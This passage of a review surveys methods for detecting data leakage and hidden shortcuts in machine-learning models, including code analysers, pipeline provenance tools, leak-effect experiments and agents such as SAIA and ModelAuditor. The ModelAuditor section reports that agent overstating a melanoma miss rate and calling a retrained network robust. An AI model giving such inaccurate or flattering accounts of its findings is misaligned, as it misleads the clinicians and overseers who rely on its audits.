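To test the tool, one of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen GitHub notebooks for leaks by hand, and consulted a second researcher wherever the tool's results differed. The tool ran on 94 of the notebooks and reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real. It missed 19 others. Its precision was therefore 97.6% and its recall 67.8%. Yang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.9%, but this figure counts each notebook three times, once for each type of leak. Most of those 282 checks involved no leak, so a tool that never reported one would have scored 79%.

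Six of the misses involved libraries the tool does not support, and three involved models that the code saved to a file and reloaded. People miss leaks too. The researchers corrected their own labels for seven notebooks, and in the wider collection an average of 293 lines separated the leaking operation from the training step.

That collection held 107,603 GitHub notebooks, and the tool flagged 29.6% of them: 18.5% for multi-test leakage, 12.3% for preprocessing leakage and 6.5% for overlap leakage, with some flagged for more than one type. It flagged 16.2% of the tutorials, which other people may copy. Some of the multi-test alarms are probably false, because a data scientist may keep the final test set outside the notebook.

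Urban and colleagues' analysis tracks which rows and columns each variable contains, so it can catch a split that is off by a single row. In one real notebook on heart disease, the programmer ended the training set one row too late, so the same row appeared in both the training and test sets. Yang and colleagues' tool would miss this mistake because it normally treats a split as correct.

The newer analysis raised 27 alarms on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of the alarms to be real, a precision of 93%. Both false alarms arose because different objects have a function called `fit_transform`, which causes leakage when it scales numbers but not when it only turns category names into codes. Recall is unknown because nobody searched the remaining notebooks for missed leaks.

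The real alarms came from at most 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' tool flagged preprocessing leakage in about 56% of 670 notebooks from two Kaggle competitions, where entrants often merged the training and test files before preparing them. These figures differ too much for either to be a safe estimate of how common leakage is on Kaggle.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds Yang and colleagues' analysis into an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension covers the same three types of leakage, highlights the line at fault and offers a repair, either from a fixed recipe or from a language model. For preprocessing leakage, the recipe moves the split above the preprocessing. For multi-test leakage, it inserts a call to a placeholder function, `load_test_data()`, and the developer still has to find new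 test data.

Truong and colleagues did not measure how accurately the extension detects leaks, and relied on the earlier figures. Their trial covered 31 files and three student volunteers, who were very satisfied with the extension. They acknowledge that the repairs need checking. In their printed example of the preprocessing repair, the moved line splits a variable before the code creates it.

### Checking a pipeline while it runs

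A tool that only reads code has to infer which rows end up where. Running the code removes much of this uncertainty. *Screening Native ML Pipelines with "ArgusEyes"* (Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, 2022) presented an early system that does this. ArgusEyes runs a pipeline, the whole chain of steps from loading the data to scoring the model, and stores its inputs and outputs. It also records the provenance of each output row, which is the list of input records that went into it. For instance, {(1,4), (2,7)} means that a row came from record 4 of the first input table and record 7 of the second.

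If an input record contributed to both a training row and a test row, the training and test sets may overlap, however many steps lie in between. This is not always a fault, because two customers' rows may legitimately draw on the same entry in a product table. ArgusEyes identifies which outputs are features, labels and predictions by comparing the pipeline with a template, such as one for classification tasks.

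A later demonstration, *Proactively Screening Machine Learning Pipelines with ArgusEyes* (2023), added the system to continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever developers change their code. Users declare in advance which problems it should check for, and in one of the three demonstrations it found leakage in a pipeline that predicts prices. Members of the same group have since moved from finding faults to suggesting repairs. In *mlidea*, Grafberger, Groth and Schelter (2025) describe "shadow pipelines", hidden variants of the user's pipeline that detect problems and test changes while the user is still developing it.

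Both approaches work only on code that follows familiar patterns. Yang and colleagues' tool supports scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch for machine learning, and pandas and NumPy for handling data. It cannot track data that the code writes to a file and reads back, and the team warns that it is easy to deceive on purpose. The ArgusEyes prototype handled classification pipelines written with pandas, scikit-learn and Keras. It recorded provenance through a library that Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) describe in *mlinspect*. Users of that library don't have to annotate their code, but it relies on the standard building blocks of popular libraries. ArgusEyes also needs the data, code that runs without errors, and enough computing time to run it. Static analysis needs none of these, and Yang and colleagues' tool took about three seconds per notebook.

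### Which leaks matter, and which can code reveal?

A program can detect a leak without showing whether it changes the result. Roth measured the effect of leaks by running pairs of experiments on 2,047 public datasets. Both runs in a pair used the same data, five-fold cross-validation and random seed, and differed only in one deliberate leak, so the difference in AUROC is the effect of that leak. The datasets were all tables with two possible outcomes, and had medians of about 1,900 rows and 18 input columns. Roth set half of them aside to confirm the findings from the other half, and the main effects were almost identical in both.

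| Leak | Average change in AUROC | Can a code analyser see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all the data | 0.000 | Yes |
| Selecting columns on all the data, fewer columns than rows | +0.001 | Yes |
| The same, with more than one column per ten rows | +0.018 | Yes |
| Replacing each category with its average label, computed on all the data | +0.021 | Yes |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 | Only if the code contains the repeated tests |
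| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 | Only if the code contains the repeated tests |
| Copies of test rows in the training data, at a rate of 10% | +0.013 to +0.026 | Only if the code makes the copies |
| Splitting time-ordered data at random | +0.023 | No |

Scaling before the split, the fault in the five-line example, had no effect on average. Fitting scaling, encoding and compression together on all the data lowered the score by 0.007. Preprocessing does more harm when it uses the labels and the table has many columns. Yang and colleagues give an extreme example with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels. Their code picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all the rows, and only then splits the data. The resulting classifier classifies about 76% of the test rows correctly, although it should score about 50% because there is nothing to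 learn.

Static analysers do not distinguish between these cases. Scaling was among the most common causes of preprocessing alarms in the GitHub notebooks, so many of those alarms probably concern leaks that hardly matter. Yang and colleagues corrected some of the notebooks and often saw little or no change in accuracy. They still recommend fixing the code, particularly in teaching materials, because the same habit can be harmful on other data.

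The effect of choosing the best of ten models is harder to interpret, because the chosen model may really be better. Roth compared it with a model picked at random from the same pool, so the gain of 0.040 reflects both luck and real quality. The seed experiment helps separate the two. Models that differ only in their random seed should be about equally good, so any gain from reporting the best one is luck. With 2,000 rows, choosing the best seed gained 0.059 and choosing the best model gained 0.053, which suggests that most of the gain from choosing a model was luck too. With 100,000 rows, the gains were 0.003 and 0.035, so most of the chosen model's advantage was real. Selecting on the test set is therefore mainly a danger for small and medium-sized datasets.

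The figure for seeds also depends on the setup. When Roth varied the number of seeds in a separate experiment, the best of ten random forests gained only 0.016. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it produces the same model whatever the seed.

Code analysis can detect this kind of selection when a notebook tests ten models in a loop. If someone instead runs a single cell ten times, changing the settings each time, only the last version remains in the notebook and the tool detects one test. Yang and colleagues' tool was also less accurate for multi-test leakage, which can inflate scores considerably, than for the other two types.

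Copies present a similar problem. An analyser can detect code that copies rare cases before the split, but not duplicates already in the original file or two rows that describe the same patient. Copying rare cases before the split added 0.069 to the AUROC in Roth's datasets when they had 2,000 rows. Copies inflated the scores of decision trees, which can memorise individual rows, much more than those of logistic regression.

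An analyser also cannot tell from the code whether the rows are in time order, so it cannot tell when a random split lets the model train on future data. Roth's estimate of this leak's effect is uncertain, since it rests on 14 datasets and the effect was positive in only 57% of them. Code also rarely reveals prediction-time leakage, such as the blood-pressure drug example, because it seldom shows when each variable was recorded, and Roth did not measure this type of leakage.

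This ranking of leaks may not hold for other kinds of data. Roth tested no images or text, and only one dataset in which several rows belonged to the same unit. Medical datasets often contain many images from one patient, so a split that puts the same patient's images in both the training and test sets could do much more harm than the 0.01 Roth measured.

### Inferring leakage from a published paper

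Readers of a paper often have neither the code nor the data. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examined whether language models can find leakage from the paper alone. The test case was a 2021 paper by Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi on a drone that recognises rescue gestures. Six people performed ten gestures in front of the drone's camera, and a neural network classified their body positions with about 99% accuracy. The 2021 paper reports using 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing.

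Varga suspects that the split mixed individual video frames, so that all six people appeared in both sets. The network could then have learned how these particular people move, which would not help a drone looking for strangers. The proportions support this, because one person out of six would normally supply about 17% of the data, not 10%. But one person might have supplied only a tenth of the frames, so Varga's earlier critique, *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (2026), goes too far in calling the overlap mathematically unavoidable.

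For the earlier critique, Varga had given three language models only the paper's learning curves, which plot accuracy and error during training, and asked whether the curves showed signs of leakage. All three answered that they did. In the later test, six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5) received the complete paper. They were asked to look at the evaluation method, the learning curves and the confusion matrix, a table of predicted against actual gestures, and to say whether the results were free from leakage. All six answered that the training and test data were not independent.

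The evidence in the models' answers was the almost perfect confusion matrix, the close match between the training and test curves, and a test accuracy that equalled or exceeded the training accuracy. The last of these can occur without leakage. Keras, the library Liu and Szirányi used, averages training accuracy over each pass through the data, while the network is still improving, but measures test accuracy at the end of the pass.

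The case shows that current models can recognise a suspicious evaluation and explain what is wrong with it. They also used the fact that the data came from only six people, which code analysers ignore. But one case cannot show how often such judgements are right. Varga included no papers with sound evaluations, so a model that answered "leakage" every time would have achieved the same perfect result. The evidence for a leak also comes from the published paper, not from a new experiment that trains and tests on different people, so "leakage" is only probably the correct answer. The agreement among six models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably learned the same warning signs from similar texts. Varga also regards the models' answers as a supplement to expert review, not as proof.

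### Do models notice a data risk when nobody asks?

Varga's prompts named leakage as the problem to look for. Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026), in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, studied how agents perform without such a hint. In their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, an agent must turn raw files into data ready for analysis. The files contain known hazards, such as inconsistent units or gaps in coverage. Each of the ten task groups has a plain version and versions whose prompt draws attention to a hazard. A program checks the values in the agent's output and searches the agent's written answer for keywords that indicate a warning to the user.

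Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mentioned 57% of the hazards when the prompt did not name them and 76% when it did. Chen and Arifuzzaman then had the same model first write a plan covering its goals, input files and expected outputs, and added a step that checked the finished work and could send it back. The rates rose to 74% and 93%. Neither step gave the model new information about the hazards, so many of the original omissions were not due to a lack of knowledge.

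Task scores rose as well, by about a quarter. Most of that gain came from the planning step, which asked the agent to think about the data beforehand, and from more lenient handling of badly formatted answers. Checking and retrying helped less than planning, contributing only about 6%.

The agents missed some types of hazard far more often than others. Without the planning step, Haiku missed one of 19 problems with units, but all 18 mismatches between the data and its documentation. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of the unit problems and 18 of 19 documentation mismatches.

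The benchmark provides little evidence about leakage in particular, because only two of its hazards are forms of leakage, and each occurs in a single group of tasks. One is look-ahead, the use of a value that was not yet available on the date in question. The other is survivorship bias, which arises, for example, when an analysis of past share prices includes only the companies that are still in the index today. The keyword search is also an imperfect measure of understanding. On one task, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation but did not follow the documented rules in its code.

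## How does an experimenting agent find which visual features a model relies on?

Code analysis cannot reveal which visual features a trained image model uses. Masking and heat maps narrow the search to part of an image, but someone still has to guess which property of that part matters, then change it and check whether the prediction changes. An agent (a language model that can call tools, see the results and choose its next step) can make and test such guesses.

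*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents an agent of this kind called SAIA. The user names a model to audit and something it detects, such as suits. SAIA then looks for other features that raise or lower the model's score, and describes them in a sentence. It needs only query access, the ability to send images to the model and read the scores, without seeing the weights or training data.

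### The loop, step by step

1. SAIA retrieves the photographs that the audited model scores highest in ImageNet, a large public collection, and lists the features they share.
2. It writes a short Python program to test these features. The program generates images from text or edits existing ones, for instance by changing the colour of a suit, and collects the model's scores.
3. It revises its list and runs more experiments until it settles on a conclusion, for example that the model favours suits in offices.
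4. A separate language model turns the conclusion into descriptions of ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 include a suit, but only the high group has the suspected feature. An image generator draws them and the audited model scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it examines the images with unexpected scores, forms new hypotheses and goes back to step 2.

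Most runs end after two to four rounds. After ten rounds without success, SAIA returns whichever conclusion best predicted the scores. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

A conference poster by Li and colleagues shows how the agent SAIA searched for the features behind a suit detector's scores. The top photographs scored between 0.75 and 0.82. SAIA first tested black suits, and three examples scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22, so colour did not explain the results. Suits in corporate settings scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76. These scores were hardly more consistent, but SAIA concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings.

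The conclusion failed the test in step 4 because some corporate images scored low and some images without a corporate setting scored high. In the next round, SAIA tried suits seen from an angle, then compared men with women, and concluded that the detector gave higher scores to suits worn by men. When it tested this conclusion, the examples in the high group scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those in the low group scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17, so SAIA stopped.

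A failed test can also narrow a conclusion instead of overturning it. SAIA first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings. When it tested this, images of classrooms without people scored only moderately, and images of a child playing with a teddy bear scored highest. SAIA used these results to guide its next experiments.

### MAIA, the predecessor

The experimental part of the loop comes from MAIA, an earlier agent that Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA used GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images, and had similar tools for generating and editing images. It ran experiments until it reached a conclusion but did not test that conclusion on new images.

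MAIA can help remove a shortcut. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise four dog breeds, each shown mostly against its own type of background. It classified 73.1% of test images correctly when breeds and backgrounds were paired differently. MAIA experimented on 50 informative units in the network's last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only those units reached 83.7%. When a standard statistical method picked 22 units using the skewed data, accuracy was 75.7%. That method reached 86.5% only when it used data that balanced breeds across backgrounds, which MAIA never had.

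Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needed human supervision, because it drew conclusions from small samples and tended to favour evidence that supported its existing hypotheses. SAIA's extra test addresses both problems by requiring each conclusion to predict the scores of 20 new images.

Because they run experiments, such agents also use more resources than methods that label a feature in one pass. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA is impractical for describing thousands of features inside a network but practical for a handful.

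### A benchmark with known answers

To score an agent, researchers need models whose weaknesses they already know. Li and colleagues built 130 of them by combining existing networks. In each model, one network detects an object, such as a bird, and another checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If O(x) is the object detector's score for image x, the combined model outputs

- a random value between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent;
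- O(x) if the object and the attribute are both present;
- (1 − α) × O(x) if the object is present but the attribute is missing.

The strength factor α runs from 0 for no reliance to 1 for complete reliance. If the detector scores a bird at 0.8, that score drops to 0.4 with α = 0.5 when the bird is away from the beach, and to 0.08 with α = 0.9.

This formula comes from the poster because the paper is inconsistent about α. The main text describes α as the factor that multiplies the score, so a higher α would mean weaker reliance, but it also associates higher values with stronger reliance. The appendix labels α = 1 "no discount" but reports that accuracy collapses as α rises. The poster's version fits the reported results, in which the effect is stronger at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.5.

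The benchmark covers 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on the object's colour or material, its surroundings, its state (such as an umbrella being open), and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Thirty of the models reverse a familiar association, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. An agent that only guesses from stereotypes should fail on these models.

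The main measure is the predictiveness score, which records how well a description predicts the audited model's behaviour. A language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The researchers then apply a threshold to the audited model's actual scores, so that each image counts as high or low:

predictiveness = (images whose actual level matches the predicted level) / 20

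If nine of the ten "high" images and eight of the ten "low" images behave as predicted, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. A description unrelated to the model's behaviour would score 0.5 on average.

### Does testing its own conclusions help?

The predictiveness score of SAIA's descriptions rose steadily over the rounds, at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and approached that of the correct description. It ended clearly above the scores of three alternatives: a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, the most predictive description from ten such agents run independently, and a method that described the highest-scoring photographs without experiments.

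SAIA gets several attempts and stops when one passes a test that closely resembles the final measure. Picking the best of several attempts raises a score by itself, as Roth found when choosing among random seeds. The comparison with ten agents matters most because they had this advantage too. SAIA still did better, which suggests that it learned something from its failed conclusions.

A predictive description can still name the wrong feature. If most of an image generator's office pictures show men, "offices" will predict the scores of a detector that favours men. Li and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4 the correct description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative method, and asked which candidate was closer in meaning to the correct one. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative method. It chose SAIA's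 description less often at α = 0.5.

This advantage is modest, since 50% would mean no preference. The figure measures how often the judge preferred SAIA, so it does not show that SAIA was right 60% of the time. The judge has to pick one candidate even when both name the right feature or both miss it, and such cases pull the figure towards 50%.

Experimenting does not help in every setting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain what individual components of language models do in six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well when it worked as an agent and designed its own experiments as when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

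Part of the reason may be that the answers were easy to guess or remember. Claude could recite one of the published analyses, including the positions of individual components, without running any experiment. Its accuracy on that task fell sharply when the team scrambled most of the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. SAIA's benchmark avoids published answers, but many of its planted preferences are stereotypes that a language model could guess. The 30 reversed models are therefore the better test, and SAIA scored lower on them than on the familiar versions, though its scores still improved over the rounds.

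### Two features at once

Li and colleagues built ten more models that each rely on two features. Five respond fully only when both features are present. For example, one bench detector responds fully only when the bench is wooden and on a beach. The other five respond fully when either feature is present. The table shows how many features each agent identified.

| Models | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
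|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Both features needed | MAIA-style | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either feature enough | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either feature enough | MAIA-style | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

SAIA's success rate thus fell from 80% to 20%, although with five models per group each model accounts for 20 percentage points.

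The stopping rule explains part of the gap. Suppose SAIA has concluded that a detector favours wooden benches. If a high score requires a beach as well, wooden benches in parks and gardens will score low, so the high and low groups won't separate and SAIA will keep looking. If either wood or a beach is enough, every wooden bench will score high, and metal benches will score low unless they are on a beach. The groups will then separate well, and SAIA will stop before finding that a beach also raises the score.

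Li and colleagues suggest this as the likely cause, but it can explain only one of SAIA's four failures, since SAIA found neither feature in the other three. They also observed that the agent had trouble isolating the features, possibly in part because changing one feature at a time reveals little in such models. If SAIA changes a wooden bench on a beach to a metal one, the beach keeps the score high, and if it moves the wooden bench to a street instead, the wood does. SAIA's conclusion for the bench detector was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden.

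Medical images may present the same difficulty. If an agent edited out only the metal left/right marker in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, other regions would still reveal the source. The model's score might barely change, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the model does not use a shortcut.

### Results on two widely used models

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP, which matches images with text, and on a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for self-driving cars. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and scientists by a traditional laboratory. It reported that YOLOv8 relies on crossings and side-on walking poses to detect pedestrians, and favours bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

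The researchers tested these preferences by selecting real photographs with and without each suspected feature and comparing the average scores. They had no correct answer to check against because nobody had planted the preferences.

| Model and target | Generated images: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
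| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences are in the same direction in both kinds of image, but their sizes change. CLIP's preference for wine glasses with the suspected feature almost vanished in real photographs, while the differences for YOLOv8 grew. That growth may have other causes, because photographs of people at crossings can also differ from other street scenes in distance or lighting.

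Whether these preferences are faults depends on how the model is used. A classroom is reasonable evidence that someone in a photograph is a teacher, but a self-driving car must also detect pedestrians who are not near a crossing.

### What limits the method

SAIA's experiments depend on the quality of its images. To test how it handles a faulty image generator, Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with blank text, which produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases and either ignored the images or changed its approach.

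The team also tested SAIA on a tie detector that prefers men, varying how often the image generator drew a man when SAIA asked for "a person". SAIA found the preference at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. An agent that never sees a woman in a tie has no reason to suspect that gender affects the detector, and even the unmodified generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

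Edits can fail in less obvious ways. MAIA's editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object when instructed, so Shaham and colleagues told the agent to ask for a replacement instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some other editing methods make changes too faint to see, or change a person's gender along with their hair colour. When an edit changes two features at once, nobody can tell which one affected the score. Li and colleagues warn that image quality limits the method for rare subjects, which probably include most medical scans.

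SAIA is also limited by its language model's expectations, because it can test only the features that the model proposes. Li and colleagues name this as the likely reason for its lower scores on the reversed stereotypes. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but a newer model would not necessarily remove the problem, because newer models differ widely in how easily an early hypothesis misleads them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a hypothesis before they searched for evidence. This increased the rate of wrong answers by more than 40 percentage points for two GPT-5.6 models and had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. However, those agents were doing search tasks, not image experiments.

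*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a newer image generator for similar tests on a computer simulation of neurons in a monkey's visual system. Gemini 3.0 Pro turns a hypothesis about a neuron into image prompts, and Imagen 4.0 generates the images. The study then ranks the simulated neuron's response to these images against its responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images, to check whether the response is strong compared with those to ordinary photographs.

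The benchmark is also easier than a real audit. Each planted reliance is on a feature that can be described in words, and it changes the score by a fixed proportion. A trained network may combine many weak cues, or use a scanner's noise pattern that no prompt describes. The benchmark models give a score of at most 0.1 when the object is absent, whatever the background. Real shortcuts can cause false positives, as when a chest drain makes a network report a collapsed lung that is not there. SAIA's final test would not catch this error, because all 20 of its images contain the object.

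### Searching real images for unexpected associations

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected features without generating images. Its method audits models that rank images by how well they match a text query. It needs a collection of images of one subject, such as faces, but no labels or classification task.

A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption and merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". The audited model then ranks the images for the query. For each feature e, SPELUNKA computes

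Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

If 30% of all faces are smiling but 45% of the top-ranked ones are, Δ is 0.15. SPELUNKA reports a feature if the 95% confidence interval for Δ excludes zero, and usually only if the shift is at least five percentage points.

When Parent and colleagues used the image model AIMv2 to search a collection of faces for "good", smiling faces were over-represented among the top results. For the query "person", the share of images described as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top results than in the whole collection.

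Errors in the captions do not necessarily reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions 60% of real smiles and reports a smile in 10% of unsmiling faces. The expected shift in the captions is then (0.6 − 0.1) times the true shift, so it is half as large but has the same sign. This assumes the error rates are the same in the top-ranked images as in the rest. If the captioner recognises smiles more easily in sharp, well-lit photographs and the audited model ranks such photographs higher, SPELUNKA could report a preference for smiles that does not exist.

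Parent and colleagues checked 15 of the associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same sign there. The exception was smiling, which one version of CLIP ranked lower in the first collection and slightly higher in the second. Some of the other associations became much weaker, such as one model's preference for shirts, which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

The paper's headline result is an average AUROC of 0.93 for a classifier trained to predict whether an image was in the top 5% for a query, using only the image's similarity to the 16 features with the largest shifts. For jewellery, the AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative method. With only two features, it fell to 0.56, below three of the four alternatives. A high AUROC means that the features together predict which images rank in the top 5%, but it does not show that the model uses each feature or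 how many of the reported associations are false alarms.

Unlike G-AUDIT, SPELUNKA does not need attributes to be recorded beforehand, but it can find only features that the captioner mentions. It also does not edit the images, so it cannot separate the effect of a smile from that of anything else smiling photographs have in common. Editing only the smile and querying the model again, as SAIA does with suits, would test the smile's effect directly.

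## How do multi-agent audits work, and when does a second agent add information?

By testing its own conclusions, SAIA did better than the best of ten agents that worked independently. Other systems divide an audit among agents that see one another's work, so that they can specialise or catch one another's mistakes. A second agent can correct the first only if it has evidence that the first lacks, or if it tends to make different mistakes. Copies of one language model reading the same text may have neither advantage.

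### How ModelAuditor chooses its tests

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, which estimates how well a medical image classifier will perform under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to in use. The user supplies the trained model and a sample of labelled images similar to its training data.

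1. ModelAuditor asks about the task and the place of use, for example whether missed cases matter more than false positives, which devices will take the images and how much the lighting varies.
2. Two sub-agents, a proposer and a critic, suggest performance measures and discuss their differences until neither objects.
3. In the same way, they choose which shifts to simulate from a catalogue of 22 image changes, such as brightness, blur, rotation, zoom and compression, and set the strength of each.
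4. A program applies these changes to a sample of the images, by default a tenth of them, and recalculates the measures.
5. ModelAuditor writes a report on likely failures and recommends changes to the training. The user can then ask questions about it.

One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plays all the roles. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50.

In one published debate about image compression, one agent proposed JPEG quality levels from 65 to 85. The other proposed 85 to 100, because the user had described the images as roughly equal in quality. They settled on 85, 90 and 95, which removed the harshest tests. This may have been sensible, but neither agent knew anything about the clinic's cameras beyond what the user had told them both.

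Kuhn and Buettner state that the debate makes audits more accurate, but they give no figures comparing it with a single agent. They also report that the chosen measures fully matched Metrics Reloaded, a set of published recommendations for image analysis. The agents' instructions summarized those recommendations, so the match mainly shows that the agents followed their instructions.

### The melanoma audit

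Kuhn and Buettner tried ModelAuditor on a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition but was already known to fail on other images. They told ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Its agents chose sensitivity (recall) and calibration as important measures, and identified lighting, zoom and compression as likely problems.

Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier worked best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged, which is rare in practice. It was also overconfident, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.11).

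ModelAuditor's answer to the user included the claim that under typical clinic lighting the model "would miss every third melanoma". The classifier's measured sensitivity under that lighting was 0.47, so it missed 53% of melanomas. Even before the lighting changed, its sensitivity was 0.59, so it missed 41%. Sensitivity fell by about a fifth (0.12 out of 0.59), so the claim is also wrong as a description of the drop. The proposer and critic could not catch this mistake because they debate only which measures and shifts to use. A single agent writes the report and answers the user's questions.

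The researchers then compared the findings with results on Fitzpatrick17, a collection of skin photographs with off-centre lesions, uneven lighting and distracting backgrounds. The classifier's AUROC was more than 15% lower on these photographs, which supports the prediction that it would do worse on them. The comparison does not show which difference was responsible, because lighting, framing and background all changed at once.

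### Does the advice improve the models?

ModelAuditor recommends image changes to apply at random during training, so that the model learns to tolerate them. Kuhn and Buettner tested this advice on three tasks, using four kinds of network for each. They compared it with training without such changes and with AutoAugment, a standard set of image changes not tailored to the task. The table gives scores averaged over the four networks, on images from institutions that supplied no training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on ill cases and the accuracy on healthy cases.

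| Task and measure | No image changes | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples, balanced accuracy | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Findings in chest X-rays, AUROC | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Skin lesions, AUROC | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

On tissue samples, the ordinary networks averaged 98.8% on images from familiar hospitals and almost 13 points less at the new one. ModelAuditor's advice recovered about 60% of that loss, and AutoAugment about 46%. Kuhn and Buettner summarise the benefit as recovering 15% to 25% of the performance lost under distribution shift, but their detailed results show a benefit outside that range. The 15% and 25% seem to come from two other results: one network's balanced accuracy on tissue samples rose by 15 points, and a measure of error in the predicted probabilities fell by up to about a quarter on skin lesions.

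On chest X-rays, nearly all of the improvement came from using any image changes, regardless of who chose them. The best evidence for tailored advice comes from the skin lesions, where AutoAugment lowered the AUROC of three of the four networks, but the advice raised the AUROC of one network there by only 0.002.

A fresh copy of ModelAuditor then audited one of the retrained tissue networks and concluded that the network could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". Yet the network's balanced accuracy was 98.1% on images from familiar hospitals and 88.4% on images from the new one. The second audit used the same catalogue of image changes that had guided the retraining, so a good result was likely. The same problem arises whenever a builder is optimised against its own reviewer.

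### What the catalogue leaves out

ModelAuditor can find only the weaknesses that its 22 image changes expose. None of these changes adds or removes a chest drain, moves a left/right marker from one X-ray to another, or pastes a calibration patch beside a lesion. One change erases a random rectangle, which could cover a marker only by chance.

Every test also starts from the user's own images, which still contain the accidental pattern. In the example of hospitals A and B, slightly darkening all the X-rays would leave each hospital's mark readable and still linked to illness, so the hospital rule would still be right about 90% of the time and the model would look robust. To expose the rule, an auditor has to break the link between the mark and the diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues did by changing how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

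Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated shifts can never be exhaustive, and recommend continued monitoring once a model is in use.

### DeepFix divides the interpretation

ModelAuditor's agents decide which tests to run, whereas the agents in *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) interpret tests that someone else designed. DeepFix first runs Deepchecks, an open-source library of standard checks, on the user's computer. The checks look for missing values, duplicates, rows shared between the training and test sets, overlapping dates, differences between the two sets, and groups on which the model does badly. The paper's figure of up to 80 checks is a total across three kinds of data. A table gets at most 44, a text dataset 19 and an image dataset 17.

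Three agents then work in parallel. One reads the dataset statistics, another the Deepchecks results, and the third a description of the saved model. A fourth agent merges their findings and looks for common causes. For example, it might connect a high error rate found by one agent with a shortage of examples in one class found by another. It also searches the web for good practice and ranks the problems by how serious and how certain they are.

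This arrangement gives each specialist different evidence, which is a better reason to use several agents than having them debate the same text. But the agents see only summaries of the data. If a scanner leaves a mark that none of the 17 image checks measures, the summaries won't show it, and having more agents read them won't help.

Seydou and Sharma evaluated DeepFix through interviews with potential users, live demonstrations and one consulting project with a company measuring food waste from photographs. The tool reported that 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. The difference in labels had a Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, of 0.92, above the alarm threshold of 0.15. Brightness, contrast and colour also differed strongly between the two sets. DeepFix recommended that the company stop development, split the data again and standardise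 how it took the photographs.

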